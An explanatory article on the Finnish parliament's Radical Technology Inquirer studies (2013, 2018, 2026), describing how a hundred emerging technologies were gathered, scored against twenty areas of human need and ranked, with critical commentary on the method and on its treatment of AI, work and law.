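# The Radical Technology Inquirer: Technology Foresight by Risto Linturi and Osmo Kuusi for the Finnish Parliament

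## What are the radical technology inquiries, and why did Finland's parliament order them?

The radical technology inquiries are two Finnish foresight studies, one from 2013 and one from 2018. Each describes a hundred emerging technologies, such as driverless cars, 3D printing and routine DNA sequencing, and ranks them by their potential effect on society. The Committee for the Future, a standing committee of the Finnish parliament, ordered both. Risto Linturi and Osmo Kuusi led the work, and their method is called the Radical Technology Inquirer (RTI). The studies are called RTI 2013 and RTI 2018 for short.

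Besides ranking technologies, the authors listed twenty areas of human need, including passenger transport, food, health care and learning, and asked what difference each technology could make to each need. Linturi, Höyssä and colleagues (2022) set out the method in the journal article *Radical Technology Inquirer*. They want to know which established ways of meeting common needs will be replaced in the next twenty years, and why. They write mainly for legislators and planners of public services, who have to decide on infrastructure and regulation well before the technologies are ready.

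### The committee and its commission

Parliament set up the Committee for the Future in 1993 as a temporary body and made it permanent in the constitutional reform of 2000. It has 17 members, like other committees. It writes parliament's reply to the report on the future that the government issues at least once a term, and it assesses the social effects of technology, but it does not usually handle bills. The committee's *Agenda 2030 Reports and Future Reports in the Parliamentary Term 2015–2018* (2019) describes it as a think tank, with the prime minister as its counterpart in the cabinet.

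In the 2011–2015 term the committee started seven sections, on subjects such as new forms of learning, crowdsourcing and "black swans" (surprises). Ville Vähämäki, a Finns Party MP, chaired the section on radical technologies. Its task was to spot early signs of technological change that the other sections could use and, in the longer run, to give the committee better foresight tools. In autumn 2012 it ordered a preliminary study from Kuusi on how organisations around the world forecast technology.

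By then the committee already had a fair idea of what it wanted. Kuusi (2013), in *Tulevaisuuden radikaalit teknologiset ratkaisut* ("Radical technological solutions of the future"), started from a "top 20+80" list, which would rank and fully describe twenty technologies and briefly mention eighty more. The list would be updated continuously, every year or once per four-year electoral term. The committee had accepted three linked tenders for the work in December 2012, so Kuusi's study could shape the tool's design but not the decision to build it.

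None of the methods Kuusi reviewed was enough on its own. In multi-criteria decision analysis, evaluators weight explicit criteria and score the options against them, which helps to rank candidates but hardly helps to find them. Patent counts show which fields are active. Kuusi found about 400 patents on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, up to February 2010, and 3,100 more by the end of 2012. But a technology that is just starting to rise has few patents. Delphi surveys, which question a panel of experts over several rounds, tend to identify technologies that have already proved their importance, at least when the organisers average the views of middling experts. Kuusi had more hope for panels of creative leading figures who must challenge one another's arguments. He thought public participation, which the internet had made far easier, was most useful for keeping a list up to date.

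The remaining approach was informed intuition, and he considered the yearly list of ten breakthroughs in *MIT Technology Review* the most important example. He went through 57 of the list's picks, including every one from 2008 to 2012. He saw no reason to doubt the compilers' expertise, but he worried that their criteria were probably not the best ones for Finland.

### Vähämäki's case for a new method

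Vähämäki was harsher in his preface to the 2013 study. He wrote that almost anyone can list important technologies, but hardly anyone can explain why one item ranks above another. He attributed some lists to entertainment and suspected that others reflected their authors' interests. *100 opportunities for Finland and the world* (Linturi, Kuusi and Ahlqvist, 2015) gives the preface in English.

Vähämäki's main objection was that published lists nearly always mix technologies at different stages of development, from a researcher's early idea to a product about to go on sale. He held that this makes comparison impossible. It also makes it hard for a government to know what to do, since an early idea needs research money while a nearly finished product may need a domestic pilot or help with sales.

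He asked the authors for a tool that would rank technologies automatically, which he called a staggering challenge. He also hoped it would identify new ones long before they reached the international top-ten lists. RTI 2013 was not automatic. By the authors' own account, its assessments of the effects on the twenty areas of need were "ad hoc judgments of four evaluators". But the method recorded the criteria and each score, so critics can inspect and dispute them. This answers the complaint about unexplained rankings, though the ranking still depended on the opinions of a very small group.

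Linturi worked at the company Sovelto at the time. The committee calls him the chief developer of its foresight method in its summary of his *Pandemic technologies* (2020), a study of the covid-19 crisis. Kuusi, an adjunct professor with a long record in technology foresight, worked through his firm What Futures. The third author of RTI 2013, Toni Ahlqvist, was a researcher at VTT, the Technical Research Centre of Finland. He went on to co-write *Miten edistää hallituksen ja eduskunnan välistä tulevaisuusdialogia?* (Dufva and Ahlqvist, 2015), on how the government and parliament could improve their dialogue about the future, but he was not an author of the 2018 report. Olli Hietanen, the committee's permanent expert, was the fourth evaluator.

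Vähämäki later chaired the steering group for RTI 2018 and co-authored the 2022 article on the method. His preface to the second study calls it "perhaps the most important book ever written about radical technologies". He was a sponsor of the work, so both this praise and his claims that the method is unique deserve skepticism.

### The basic concepts: the case of passenger transport

People need to travel, and they want to do so comfortably, safely, at a reasonable cost and with some freedom of choice. All the organisations and people involved in meeting that need, from car makers and bus companies to road planners and drivers, form a *value-producing network*. Each study covers twenty of these networks. They differ from industries in that one organisation can belong to several at once. A hospital, for example, provides housing, security, meals and logistics as well as treatment.

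The *dominant regime* is the way a need is mostly met today. For passenger transport, that means private cars with a driver, plus public transport. The regime also includes driving licences, parking rules, the taxi trade and the habit of owning a car. The *challenger regime* is a different way of meeting the same need, which new technologies could make possible. Here it is driverless transport as a service, in which a household owns no car and calls one when it needs one. RTI 2018 expected the two regimes to exist side by side by 2037, with the balance shifting between them.

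An *anticipated radical technology* is one of the hundred ranked items, each a cluster of technical solutions that could serve the same function, regardless of who makes them or how they work. RTI 2013 uses the older term "radical technological solution". Linturi and colleagues think of each cluster as a bottleneck that may soon open. Solar panels and fuel cells both produce electricity, but they count as separate technologies because different problems hold them back.

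The driverless car is one of the hundred technologies. Several of its components have their own entries because they also have uses outside cars. In a score table from April 2018, Linturi (2018) gives four of the 25 highest-ranked technologies the top mark for passenger transport, 20 impact points: the driverless car, imaging and positioning, real-time 3D sensing of the surroundings, and fast-improving batteries. A technology gets that mark only if the challenger regime cannot do without it. Neural networks, which rank first overall, get 10 points. Calling the driverless car essential to driverless transport is somewhat circular, and the 2022 article acknowledges that in such cases a technology and a transformation may look like two aspects of the same thing.

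But people can adopt a new technology without changing the regime much. An electric car fits the challenger regime well, but its owner can still drive it to work on the old roads with the old licence. RTI 2013 similarly warns that if driverless cars simply went on sale, without any preparation by society, traffic and its costs would grow.

RTI 2013 expected large benefits from robot cars if Finland prepared for them. Finland had nearly three million passenger cars, which carried 1.2 people on average and cost about €20 billion a year in total to run. RTI 2013 estimated that a million shared robot cars could reach anyone's door in under three minutes, even at rush hour, and save the country €10–20 billion a year. That total is hard to reach from the report's own numbers. Cutting running costs by a third would save about €7 billion, and collisions cost €2 billion in all. The remaining €1–11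 billion would have to come from parking, subsidies and the time people now spend driving, and the report gives no annual figure for any of these.

The inquiries cover all twenty networks at once because the technology that disrupts one network often develops in another. Lithium batteries owed their early progress to mobile phones, and only later became credible in cars and then as storage for the power grid. A forecaster who watched only the car industry would have noticed them late. Large national exercises in Japan and Germany had also surveyed technology across many fields, but Linturi and colleagues describe these as "technology push" studies and offer the value-producing networks as the missing demand side.

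### From Finnish exports to society at large

RTI 2013 had an economic purpose. It looked ahead to 2030, and a technology had to be available by 2020 to qualify, so that it would have a decade to spread. It scored each technology's global promise, Finland's competence in it and Finland's access to the relevant markets. The Finnish original, *Suomen sata uutta mahdollisuutta* ("A hundred new opportunities for Finland") (Linturi, Kuusi and Ahlqvist, 2013), has a chapter on seventeen export areas, from machine parts and paper to the fur trade and tourism. It also makes policy recommendations on competition law, legal obstacles and skills. Little of this appears in the English edition, which leaves out the assessments specific to Finland.

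RTI 2018 moved the horizon to 2037 and replaced the export analysis with consultations with trade unions, ministries and research institutes about the effects on each network. In his preface to *Societal transformation 2018–2037* (Linturi and Kuusi 2018), Vähämäki explains that he wanted a hundred legislative objectives and a hundred future professions to go with the hundred technologies. He got two hundred professions. In Linturi's draft page on energy, the objectives include a law that would let small local grids run independently of the national one, and the professions include solar-panel cleaner and recycler of energy scrap. A twenty-year horizon suited this work because it leaves time to plan and carry out changes in law and public investment.

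Expectations also rose. By 2037, several of the technologies are each expected to affect organisations and everyday life more than the internet and smartphones have, according to parliament's summary of the study, reprinted in the Global Trends and Future Scenarios Index's *Societal Transformations 2018 to 2037*.

The names of the networks also reflect the change of aim. In 2013 the travel network was called "Automation of passenger vehicle traffic", which included the forecast in the name. In 2018 it became "Passenger transport", a need that automation may or may not come to serve. The new name is an improvement because it lets readers ask whether the old way of doing things will last.

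The same revision introduced the vocabulary of regimes, which comes from Frank Geels, a scholar of technological transitions. In his model, innovations develop in small niches and may gradually link up to challenge a regime that rules, habits and contracts keep stable. Vähämäki suggests that RTI 2018 has to some extent improved on the model, since nobody had tried to apply it to every function of society at once. Linturi and colleagues are more careful. They keep the regimes but leave out the detailed interactions between niches, which they do not think anyone can foresee over twenty years. They may well be right, but as a result RTI 2018 describes the present arrangement, a possible rival, and the obstacles and interests involved, with much less on how the rival would replace the present arrangement.

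### The publications and their dates

The committee numbers its publications by year, but the year in the number is not always the year of printing. Kuusi's preliminary study is 2/2013 and the Finnish RTI 2013 is 6/2013. The English edition, which Kuusi and Anna-Leena Vasamo translated and updated, is 11/2014 but was printed in 2015. A follow-up, the Committee for the Future's *Technological change 2013-2016* (2016), is 2/2016.

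RTI 2018 appeared in Finnish under the old title with the years 2018–2037 added. The 485-page English version, *Societal transformation 2018–2037*, is numbered 10/2018 but was printed in 2019, so it is also cited as Linturi and Kuusi (2019). Later studies applied the method to genetic engineering (3/2020), the pandemic (4/2020, in Finnish only) and sustainable development (1/2021), and the journal article followed in 2022.

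The committee has since used generative AI in a pilot study on humanoid robots (1/2025) and a third full edition, Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues (2026), in *Societal transformations 2026*. EPTA's *Radical Technology Inquirer*, a project overview from the network of European parliamentary technology assessment bodies, lists this edition as 2/2025. The edition's own record lists it as 2/2026, which fits the project's completion in May 2026.

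## How did the authors choose and rank a hundred technologies?

For both editions, the authors collected news of technical breakthroughs, sorted it into a hundred technologies and scored each technology against the twenty networks. In 2018 they also presented their work to outside experts. They changed the ranking formula between the editions, so a technology's 2013 and 2018 ranks are not directly comparable.

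### Collecting the news

Much of the evidence came through a Finnish-language Facebook group that one of the authors hosted. About 600 people had joined by summer 2014, and about 100 of them suggested sources. Accounts differ on how much the group contributed at the start. In the English edition of RTI 2013, Linturi and colleagues write that the first list of a hundred technologies came from the Facebook discussion. According to the 2022 article, Linturi and Kuusi first gathered evidence from existing technology assessments, and the group then helped complete it. The three authors made the final choice.

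For RTI 2018 the group had up to 2,600 members, who started 40–60 threads a month. Each thread had to open with a link to a new breakthrough, or to a major advance in an existing technology, that might radically affect at least one network. The authors kept 1,600 links from about 400 outlets, nearly all in English. They often preferred popular science news to the original papers because it was easier to read and obtain, and they checked the facts "when necessary". They used business news to find out who was funding the research. The links came from 213 people, about one member in twelve, and only 26 of them were women.

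*The Radical Technology Inquirer (RTI) tool for technology anticipation and evaluation* (Vasamo, 2015) contains the fullest published criticism of this stage, as carried out for the 2013 edition. Vasamo pointed out that the group excluded experts who had no Facebook profile or did not know Finnish, while it admitted uninformed opinions. Members mostly used their real names, and earlier research by Ilmola-Sheppard and Kuusi had found that anonymous contributors tend to produce more varied material. The search was also undirected, so its coverage depended on what members found interesting. Vasamo suggested using an anonymous platform and appointing technology scouts, whom large companies often use to look for new developments.

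The authors kept the Facebook group and its working language. Linturi and colleagues defend this by noting that the members look for global content, and that a large group finds things a small one would miss. They rely on constant monitoring of science news for breakthroughs that nobody in the group would expect. This partly answers the objection about language, since a Finn can post an English article. But an expert who reads no Finnish still cannot join the discussion of what the article means, and the authors do not address anonymity in their reply.

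Vasamo was not an outside evaluator, as she had worked with Kuusi on the English edition and applied quality criteria that he had co-written. She judged the results favourably on four of the six criteria for results, which cover the range and relevance of the futures described and their basis in fact. She was less impressed by how easily a wide audience could understand them. But the criteria are meant for comparing two "futures maps", and Vasamo names no rival map for the four favourable verdicts, so they give little evidence of whether another method would have done better.

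### Sorting it into technologies and needs

The authors chose one hundred technologies because the number is easy to communicate. They also found that it gave nearly every piece of evidence a sensible place, with only a small leftover category. For RTI 2018, they first sorted the articles into ten broad groups, which emerged from the material, and then divided each group into technologies. To be included, a technology needed either a recent research breakthrough or clear signs of spreading on the market. It also needed a function that could be mature and influential by 2037.

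RTI 2013 compares an entry to a forest that so far has only saplings or seeds. The evaluators judged the forest by how tall they expected its tallest trees to be in 2030, so an entry could rank high because of a single solution they expected to succeed.

How broadly the authors defined each technology affects the ranking, because a broad entry can collect points from more networks than a narrow one. In 2013, "Open data and big data" was a single entry and came second in the world list. In 2018 the authors split big data into several entries, because most of its unrealised potential had moved from producing data to processing it. Some of the 2018 entries are much broader than others. "Neural networks and deep learning" covers a whole family of methods, while "Curing and preventing dementia" covers one medical goal.

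To set the boundaries of the networks, Linturi began with an intuitive list and compared it with industrial classifications and directories like the Yellow Pages. He asked which need each kind of organisation mainly serves, and added a network when none fitted. He placed churches, for example, under meaning in life. The authors also checked the list against eight dimensions of well-being from an international commission on measuring social progress.

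Linturi and Kuusi admit that the result is coarse and that the check has a basic weakness, because what people want depends partly on what technology offers them. Settling Mars, for example, may one day be a major human goal. Their model includes a hypothetical extra network called "Wasteland" for such needs, and they respond to the criticism by saying they expect to add and remove networks as needs change. This is reasonable for a list that someone keeps revising, but less reassuring for a legislator using the 2018 list to plan for 2037.

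Researchers who used Geels's theory of transitions, the multi-level perspective, to look ahead had mostly studied one regime at a time, usually energy or transport. Linturi and colleagues gave up detail to cover all twenty networks at once. They describe each technology only by its maturity, the bottleneck it would relieve, and the interest and money it attracts.

The authors list the resulting lack of step-by-step paths from 2018 to 2037 among the method's limitations. They reply that each entry includes several competing solutions, so they can anticipate that the bottleneck will open even if they can't predict which solution will succeed. That is probably enough for drafting general rules, but it is not enough for deciding which solution to fund first, and they concede that the urgency of investments may be a problem. They suggest that a model by Kuusi and Martin Meyer, which follows an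 innovation from its early uses to later ones, could help a future edition.

### The 2013 formula

RTI 2013 ranked the technologies by this score:

**Sum of impact points × (2 × maturity + scientific promise + market R&D + national competence + national access)**

Each technology gets 0, 1, 3, 5, 10 or 20 impact points for each of the twenty networks. Its maturity score is 1 if a peer-reviewed paper suggests that the solution is possible, 2 if a research institution has a prototype, 3 if several well-funded institutions have their own, and 4 if some version is on sale in a growing market. Scientific promise is scored from 0 to 2 and market R&D from 0 to 1. National competence, also scored from 0 to 1, depends on whether Finland has significant research or development skills in the field. National access is scored from 0 to 3, and the top score requires Finnish firms to have a strong position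 among the likely customers.

The second bracket can therefore range from 2 to 15. Maturity contributes up to 8 of the 15, and the two Finnish factors up to 4. Linturi and colleagues describe the weights as "intuitively selected" and invite readers to try others. Doing that properly requires the underlying spreadsheet, which Vasamo says was available only on request.

The four evaluators settled the 2,000 impact scores in face-to-face sessions. Linturi and Kuusi set the other 500 values, with Kuusi stronger on biology and materials and Linturi on information technology and electronics. For scientific promise they relied mainly on a map of highly cited research from 2003 to 2008, produced by NISTEP, a Japanese science policy institute. They acknowledged that citations lag behind the newest science, but argued that technical breakthroughs usually rest on somewhat older and more secure results.

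The authors published two rankings. The Finnish list uses the full formula, while the global list sets national competence and national access to zero for every technology. The top 25 technologies in the Finnish list got four stars, the next 25 got three, then two, then one. The edition for foreign readers uses the same stars. "Effortless 3D imaging of parts" therefore got three stars, because it ranked 32nd in the Finnish list, although it ranked 18th in the global one. A very fast form of wireless transmission gained most from the two national factors, which raised it from 49th to 29th.

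The two lists share 23 of their top 25 technologies. For a mature technology with full marks for science and market R&D, the second bracket is already 11 without the Finnish factors, so those factors can raise its score by at most 36%. The "global" list is also less global than its name suggests, because the authors chose the networks from a Western perspective and measured the impacts on the scale of the Finnish economy.

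### The 2018 formula

For RTI 2018 the authors reduced the formula to **sum of impact points × maturity** and called the result the anticipated total value. The national factors disappeared. Scientific promise and market R&D no longer had scores of their own, but the authors wrote funding and research interest into a longer maturity scale. They had looked at existing scales, including NASA's well-known one, and found that these paid too little attention to who wanted a technology and who would pay for it. In shortened form, the seven steps are:

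1. A reliable research team has published a theoretical model in which the principle works.
2. Credible laboratory tests confirm the model for the intended use.
3. A laboratory prototype does what it should, but its cost or durability is still a problem.
4. A working prototype is fit for commercial production and beats earlier solutions on benefits or cost.
5. Several well-funded companies are competing to develop a production model, or one is nearly finished.
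6. Customers are receiving products in growing numbers, and prices should fall considerably.
7. Competing products are on sale, demand is rising and there is still clear room for improvement.

Each technology gets a single maturity value for all twenty networks, which the authors count as another limitation. Their example is augmented reality glasses, which were close to maturity for remote maintenance work but much too bulky and expensive for entertainment. They reply that they lacked the resources for separate values, and that money spent on a technology for one use generally helps the others. The second point is sound but incomplete. Space programmes bought solar panels long before the panels were cheap enough to generate electricity on the ground, and a single value does not show that long delay between the two uses.

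The impact points kept their values, with new definitions:

| Points | RTI 2013 | RTI 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some added value | Concrete benefits that make the technology worth using |
| 3 | At least tens of millions of euros for Finland | €2–20 per person a year, or 1–10 hours a year |
| 5 | Over €100 million | €20–200 per person a year, or 10–100 hours a year |
| 10 | Over €1 billion | One way to make the challenger regime possible, and worth over €200 per person a year or a weekly effect on at least one person in ten |
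| 20 | Necessary for the network's main expected development | The challenger regime cannot do without it; same minimum effect as for 10 points |

In 2013 a technology could earn 3, 5 or 10 points through a large enough effect on everyday life instead of meeting the euro amount. In 2018 the evaluators measured impact in money or time, whichever showed the larger impact. Robotic legs, for instance, might save little money but let a person who now uses a walking frame climb stairs. The money bands hardly changed, since €200 for each of Finland's roughly 5.5 million people comes to €1.1 billion. The main change was at 10 points, where a technology had to help bring about the challenger regime as well as have a large effect.

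Each score is based on a short statement of what the technology could do for the network. Speech recognition could let a delivery robot talk to customers and act as a shop. Cheaper solar panels and LED lamps could make it sensible to grow more food indoors. For logistics, 70 of the hundred technologies earned at least one point. Ray guns earned a point because they could disrupt traffic, so the points measure the size of an effect, whether or not it is welcome. The evaluators left out indirect effects. If virtual reality leads people to buy fewer physical goods, that does not count under logistics.

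Linturi and Kuusi made all 2,000 evaluations and finalised them after comments from the Facebook group and expert panels. Finnish innovation organisations independently invited 88 participants to 12 workshops, two on the overall structure and ten on the individual networks. Participants mostly agreed on what the challenger regime would be. Food was the exception, because fully robotised farming in the countryside seemed as credible as local growing and robotic cooking. Linturi and Kuusi chose the local version because it differs more clearly from present practice. This reason is questionable because the choice helps determine which technologies can earn 10 or 20 points for food.

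The authors acknowledge that relying heavily on two people is a limitation. Vasamo had suggested a Delphi panel and more outside experts for the 2013 version. Linturi and colleagues reply that 5 points must mean the same in health care as in logistics, and that no expert knows every field well enough to ensure this. Separate panels would need an unrealistic amount of time to learn one another's subjects. They also rejected scoring by AI because they thought it would be weak at understanding social needs. Björkroth and colleagues did use AI for the 2026 edition.

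Their argument is a good reason to have the same people score everything, but not a reason for those people to be the authors or for using only one pair. A second pair could have scored a few networks independently, and the differences would have shown how much the ranking depends on who scores it. Without such a test, readers can see what Linturi and Kuusi decided but have little idea how many other informed people would have agreed.

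### What the formula rewards

Neural networks and deep learning came first in 2018. They got 20 points in four networks: automation of work, work and income, acquiring information, and power structures. They got 10 points in seven networks, 5 in another seven and 3 in the remaining two. This adds up to 191 points, and with a maturity of 5 the total is 955. Some other scores show how the two parts of the formula work:

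| Technology | Impact points | Maturity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks and deep learning | 191 | 5 | 955 |
| Autonomous cars and trucks | 134 | 5 | 670 |
| 3D scanning of surroundings and positioning | 93 | 7 | 651 |
| AI performing local work on a global basis | 159 | 4 | 636 |
| Cloud computing and storage | 57 | 7 | 399 |
| Curing and preventing dementia | 44 | 3 | 132 |

The authors call the order "merely indicative", and a single maturity step can change it. "AI performing local work on a global basis" came fourth with 636, but at maturity 5 it would have scored 795 and come second. The difference between steps 4 and 5 is roughly whether well-funded companies are already racing to turn a proven prototype into a product, and careful people could easily disagree about that. First place is more secure, since neural networks would still have led with 764 at maturity 4.

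Linturi and Kuusi use cloud computing and curing dementia to show that the method favours technologies with many uses. Cloud computing got no 20s and only one 10, but it got 1 to 5 points in each of 13 other networks. Curing dementia got 20 points for health care, 10 for existential meaning and few elsewhere. Breadth helps cloud computing, but maturity helps it more, because its impact points are only 30% higher than those for curing dementia, while its maturity is more than twice as high.

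Maturity also counts for much more than it did in 2013. Under the old global formula, a product on the market could score at most 2.2 times as high as an early idea with the same impact points, if both had full marks for science and market R&D. Under the new formula, the top maturity step counts seven times as much as the bottom one. "Drugs that prevent dementia" had four stars in 2013 and ranked 16th in the Finnish list. The new formula is probably one reason for its low score in 2018, although the evaluators also rescored everything. The authors justify multiplying by maturity by saying that each step makes the breakthrough more probable. That is surely true, but they do not show that the probability rises in equal steps from one to seven.

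The scoring deliberately rewards technologies with uses in many networks. Linturi and colleagues argue that such technologies attract investors from many industries, which makes them more likely to mature. The points also rise far more slowly than the money they represent. A technology worth €2 per person in each of four networks gets 12 points in total, while one that makes a challenger regime possible and is worth over €200 per person in a single network gets 10.

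Linturi and Kuusi use the internet of 1993 as a test case. Nobody could then have called it critical to any one network, and it would probably have got between 1 and 5 points in most of them. They think the breadth of its possible uses would still have given it a high overall score. They are right about impact points alone, since 5 points in all twenty networks make 100, more than six of the top ten technologies of 2018 have. But impact points are multiplied by maturity, and they also say that the internet's application technology was immature. Even at maturity 5 the internet would have scored 500, just below the 515 of the technology in tenth place, and at maturity 3 only 300. It might have ranked higher against the other technologies of 1993, but the multiplier still lowers the scores of the early, general technologies that they designed the scoring to catch.

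A technology that is vital to one field and useless elsewhere scores even lower. With 20 points and full maturity it gets 140, so it can never come near the top of the overall list. The health care scores, which RTI 2018 gives separately, are therefore a better starting point for a health minister. For health care, curing dementia gets 20 points, neural networks get 10 and cloud computing gets 5 at most.

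## How did the reports treat AI and robotics?

RTI 2013 has no entry called artificial intelligence. In RTI 2018, neural networks and deep learning ranked first among the hundred entries. By 2026 the authors were using generative AI, which produces text and other content on request, for most steps of the inquiry.

### The scattered pieces of 2013

In RTI 2013, Linturi and colleagues spread what would now count as AI over several entries and filed them under different headings. The chips and data that AI depends on also had entries, with much higher ranks:

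| Entry in RTI 2013 | Heading | Global rank | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely dense processors | Key enabling materials | 1 | 4 |
| Open data and big data | Social innovations | 2 | 4 |
| Pattern recognition and search | Algorithms and systemic solutions | 25 | 3 |
| Speech recognition and translation | Social innovations | 29 | 3 |
| Simulation and mapping of the brain | Algorithms and systemic solutions | 46 | 3 |
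| Predictive analytics | Algorithms and systemic solutions | 66 | 2 |

Pattern recognition has only three stars because it dropped out of the top 25 once the authors took Finland's skills and markets into account.

Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, won a major image-recognition contest in autumn 2012. Linturi and Kuusi had the bad luck to collect their first evidence over the following months. Their main guide to scientific promise was the Japanese map of research from 2003 to 2008, which was too old to show the change.

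Splitting artificial intelligence into separate entries was consistent with the method. Each entry is supposed to serve a recognisable function, and "artificial intelligence" is not a specific function. It covers different jobs, such as recognising speech and predicting demand. But a member of parliament who consulted the ranking in 2013 saw four separate items, none near the top. The ranking could not show that progress in one technique might improve all four at once.

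Robots did better than AI. Of the ten entries under the robotics heading, four are about 3D printing. Modular robotics (robots assembled from interchangeable units) ranked 15th in the world list. It got four stars, as did "A walking robot with hands". Sensitive robot hands for remote work got three stars, robotic surgery two, and robotic tailoring one. Driverless cars, exoskeletons and an "Internet for robots" appear under other headings. A technology had to be available by 2020 to qualify, so the authors evidently thought some version of the walking robot could be in use within about seven years.

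Linturi and Kuusi listed "Emotion management in robots and automatic recognition of emotions" under social innovations, alongside crowdfunding and gamification. The same group includes systems that recognise people and tools for recording and searching a person's life, and all three entries got three stars. A care robot could use these technologies to respond better to a patient, and a police force or employer could use them to watch people, but the star ratings don't distinguish between the two uses.

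### AI at the top in 2018

Seven of the top ten technologies in RTI 2018 are about machines that sense, learn or act by themselves. The exceptions are DNA reading and writing, solar panels, and platforms for the sharing economy. The full scores, which Linturi and colleagues published for the top ten, show where the evaluators expected four of these technologies to matter most:

| Network | Neural networks (1st) | Autonomous cars and trucks (2nd) | AI performing local work globally (4th) | Speech recognition (8th) |
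|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation of work | 20 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Work and income | 20 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Remote impact | 5 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Acquiring information | 20 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Proficiency and its proof | 10 | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| Safety and security | 5 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Power structures | 20 | 0 | 20 | 3 |

Each entry describes the problem to be solved, recent and expected progress, funding sources and industry's motives, with an average of 16 links to the news it draws on.

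"Neural networks and deep learning" fits awkwardly into a list organised by function. Neural networks are a kind of solution, and the goals they are used for, such as speech recognition, have their own entries.

"AI performing local work on a global basis" covers AI that remotely does work that used to require somebody on the spot. It gets 20 points for remote impact, which means affecting things where one is not present, and 20 for education and proof of skills. It gets only 5 for automation of work, which seems very low for a technology meant to do people's work. Perhaps the evaluators thought that neural networks already covered this effect, but they gave high marks to several overlapping technologies in other networks.

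Neural networks, AI performing local work and speech recognition overlap heavily. Together they have 443 impact points, but a single entry that took the highest of their three scores in each network would have 226, only 35 more than neural networks have alone. So AI holds three places in the top ten largely for the same benefits. Merging the entries would widen AI's lead, because the combined entry would score 1,130 at maturity 5.

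The high marks also reflect how the authors imagined the future of each network. Half of the twenty challenger regimes involve AI, robots or driverless vehicles. In these futures, robots load goods, put up buildings and cook food, and AI helps people learn, find information and cope with disabilities. The supporting hardware earns points too. Memristors, electronic components that can store and process information in the same place, and neural processors together get 10 points in logistics, because a small delivery drone with a lighter onboard computer can carry more freight.

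### What would happen to work?

None of the twenty networks in the 2013 report has work or income in its name, but two in RTI 2018 do. The first, automation of work, aims to replace human work with machines in an acceptable and cost-effective way. Its dominant regime is centralised automation, together with machines that people steer. The challenger is decentralised robotics based on AI and crowdsourcing. Roughly, a large factory can already afford to program a robot arm for one repeated movement, and the challenger regime could give smaller users robots that handle varied tasks.

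This network's name contains the expected solution, a fault the authors had just corrected in passenger transport. People need clean floors and completed tax returns, and automation is one way to get them.

In the second network, work and income, the goal is for people to secure their own and their families' well-being through activities that suit their skills and matter to them. Most people now do this through specialised salaried jobs. The challenger regime consists of cooperation, self-sufficiency and micro-entrepreneurship, which means running very small businesses.

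Lower search and transaction costs may explain why AI would weaken salaried employment in particular. Linturi's slides from April 2018 list ways technology affects work, including production costs, search costs, transaction costs and economies of scale. The economist Ronald Coase similarly argued that firms exist because it is often cheaper to employ people than to find and contract with a new supplier for every task. If software can find the customer, translate the conversation and handle the payment, a firm loses some of this advantage over a person working alone. The scores fit this explanation, since speech recognition and sharing-economy platforms each get 10 points for work and income.

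But neural networks get 20, which means that the challenger regime cannot do without them. That claim is too strong, because people lived by small trade, cooperation and self-sufficiency long before computers existed. The score makes sense only if the regime involves self-sufficiency at a modern standard of living, with machines doing the specialised work. It is also unclear whether AI favours small producers. Economies of scale are on Linturi's list too, and a large company with more data and money may gain more from AI than a micro-entrepreneur.

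Another difficulty is that the goal of the work and income network assumes people will support themselves by doing something. Somebody who loses a job to a machine and lives on state benefits has an income but does not meet the goal. Large-scale job loss therefore fits poorly into either network. It could count as a success for automation of work, while the definition of work and income makes new kinds of work the natural answer.

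### Proposals for law

In its formal statement on AI, *Valiokunnan lausunto TuVL 5/2018 vp* (2018), the Committee for the Future cited the inquiries as its way of keeping track of radical technologies. The statement covers the basic conditions for AI, skills, the power of algorithms, experimentation as a competitive advantage, and ethics. The committee advised Parliament to prefer general laws and to write rules for a single sector only when it has identified a clear need and the general law is not enough.

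This is in slight tension with RTI 2018, which lists its legislative objectives network by network. A reader who starts from one network, such as transport or health care, will tend to find laws to change in that field. The two approaches are compatible if someone compares the lists. For example, if liability for a machine's mistakes comes up in transport, construction and health care, that is a reason for a general rule.

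Linturi and colleagues use health care to explain how their proposals arise. The challenger regime relies on self-diagnosis, individual nutrition and game-like encouragement to stay healthy, which neural networks could help make possible. They consider it evident that current law, organisations and professional skills do not suit this regime. They leave it to politicians to decide whether the change is desirable and therefore whether to adopt the proposals.

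Linturi and Kuusi reason that in every network, parliament can speed up a transformation by removing legal and technical barriers, or slow it down by protecting those who benefit from the present system. They think removing barriers would probably not be enough in education and in help for disabled people, where the challenger regimes both rely on AI. A government that wanted these changes would have to support them actively, because power is entrenched in education and too little is invested in technology for disabled people.

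### Dangers

RTI 2018 sets out the potential benefits and threats of each transformation. In the 2022 article, the authors worry most about the speed of change. They had regarded many of the twenty transformations as hypothetical in 2013 and were somewhat surprised that by 2018 they could describe a plausible challenger regime for every network. They call this alarming and ask whether institutions and infrastructure can keep up. A large part of the car industry might collapse because it adapts too slowly, and education systems might not retrain people as fast as their skills become outdated.

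In *Towards a better future*, Linturi (2021) examined threats more systematically. He first described each challenger regime as if it had become the well-regulated mainstream without major problems. He then asked how the regime would support each of the United Nations' sustainable development goals, and what threats and tensions it would bring. This is a sensible way to compare desirable futures, but assuming good regulation is optimistic for AI, since many of the dangers come from poor regulation or none.

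Concentration of power is one example. Neural networks and AI performing local work each get 20 points for the network called power structures. The authors describe its dominant regime as regional and opaque power. In the challenger regime, decisions would depend less on location, and authority would depend on the subject at issue. The points therefore mean that this more open arrangement needs AI, but they are not evidence that AI will bring it about. A government or company with the best data and models could use the same technology to make power more opaque, and few organisations can afford to train the largest models. The authors' criteria allow for effects that either strengthen or weaken power structures, but a single number doesn't show which effect is meant.

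Some dangers can hardly affect the ranking, even if the accompanying text discusses them at length. A technology gets points for a network only if there is tangible evidence of a possible effect. In 2018, the argument that people might lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves was still mostly theoretical, so an evaluator who followed this rule had little reason to award points for it. Similarly, Linturi and Kuusi find the digitisation of human consciousness conceivable but see no evidence that the wish for it is a major driver of technology.

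The scoring also cannot capture system-wide failure, because the evaluators scored each technology separately and left out indirect effects. If driverless lorries, automated warehouses and payment systems all relied on the same faulty software, the damage would come from their dependence on one another, and adding up their separate scores would not show this.

### From subject to research tool

In the 2022 article, written before ChatGPT came out at the end of that year, Linturi and colleagues rejected scoring by AI. They doubted that AI understood social needs, and doubted even more that it could imagine how people might meet those needs by means that do not fully exist yet.

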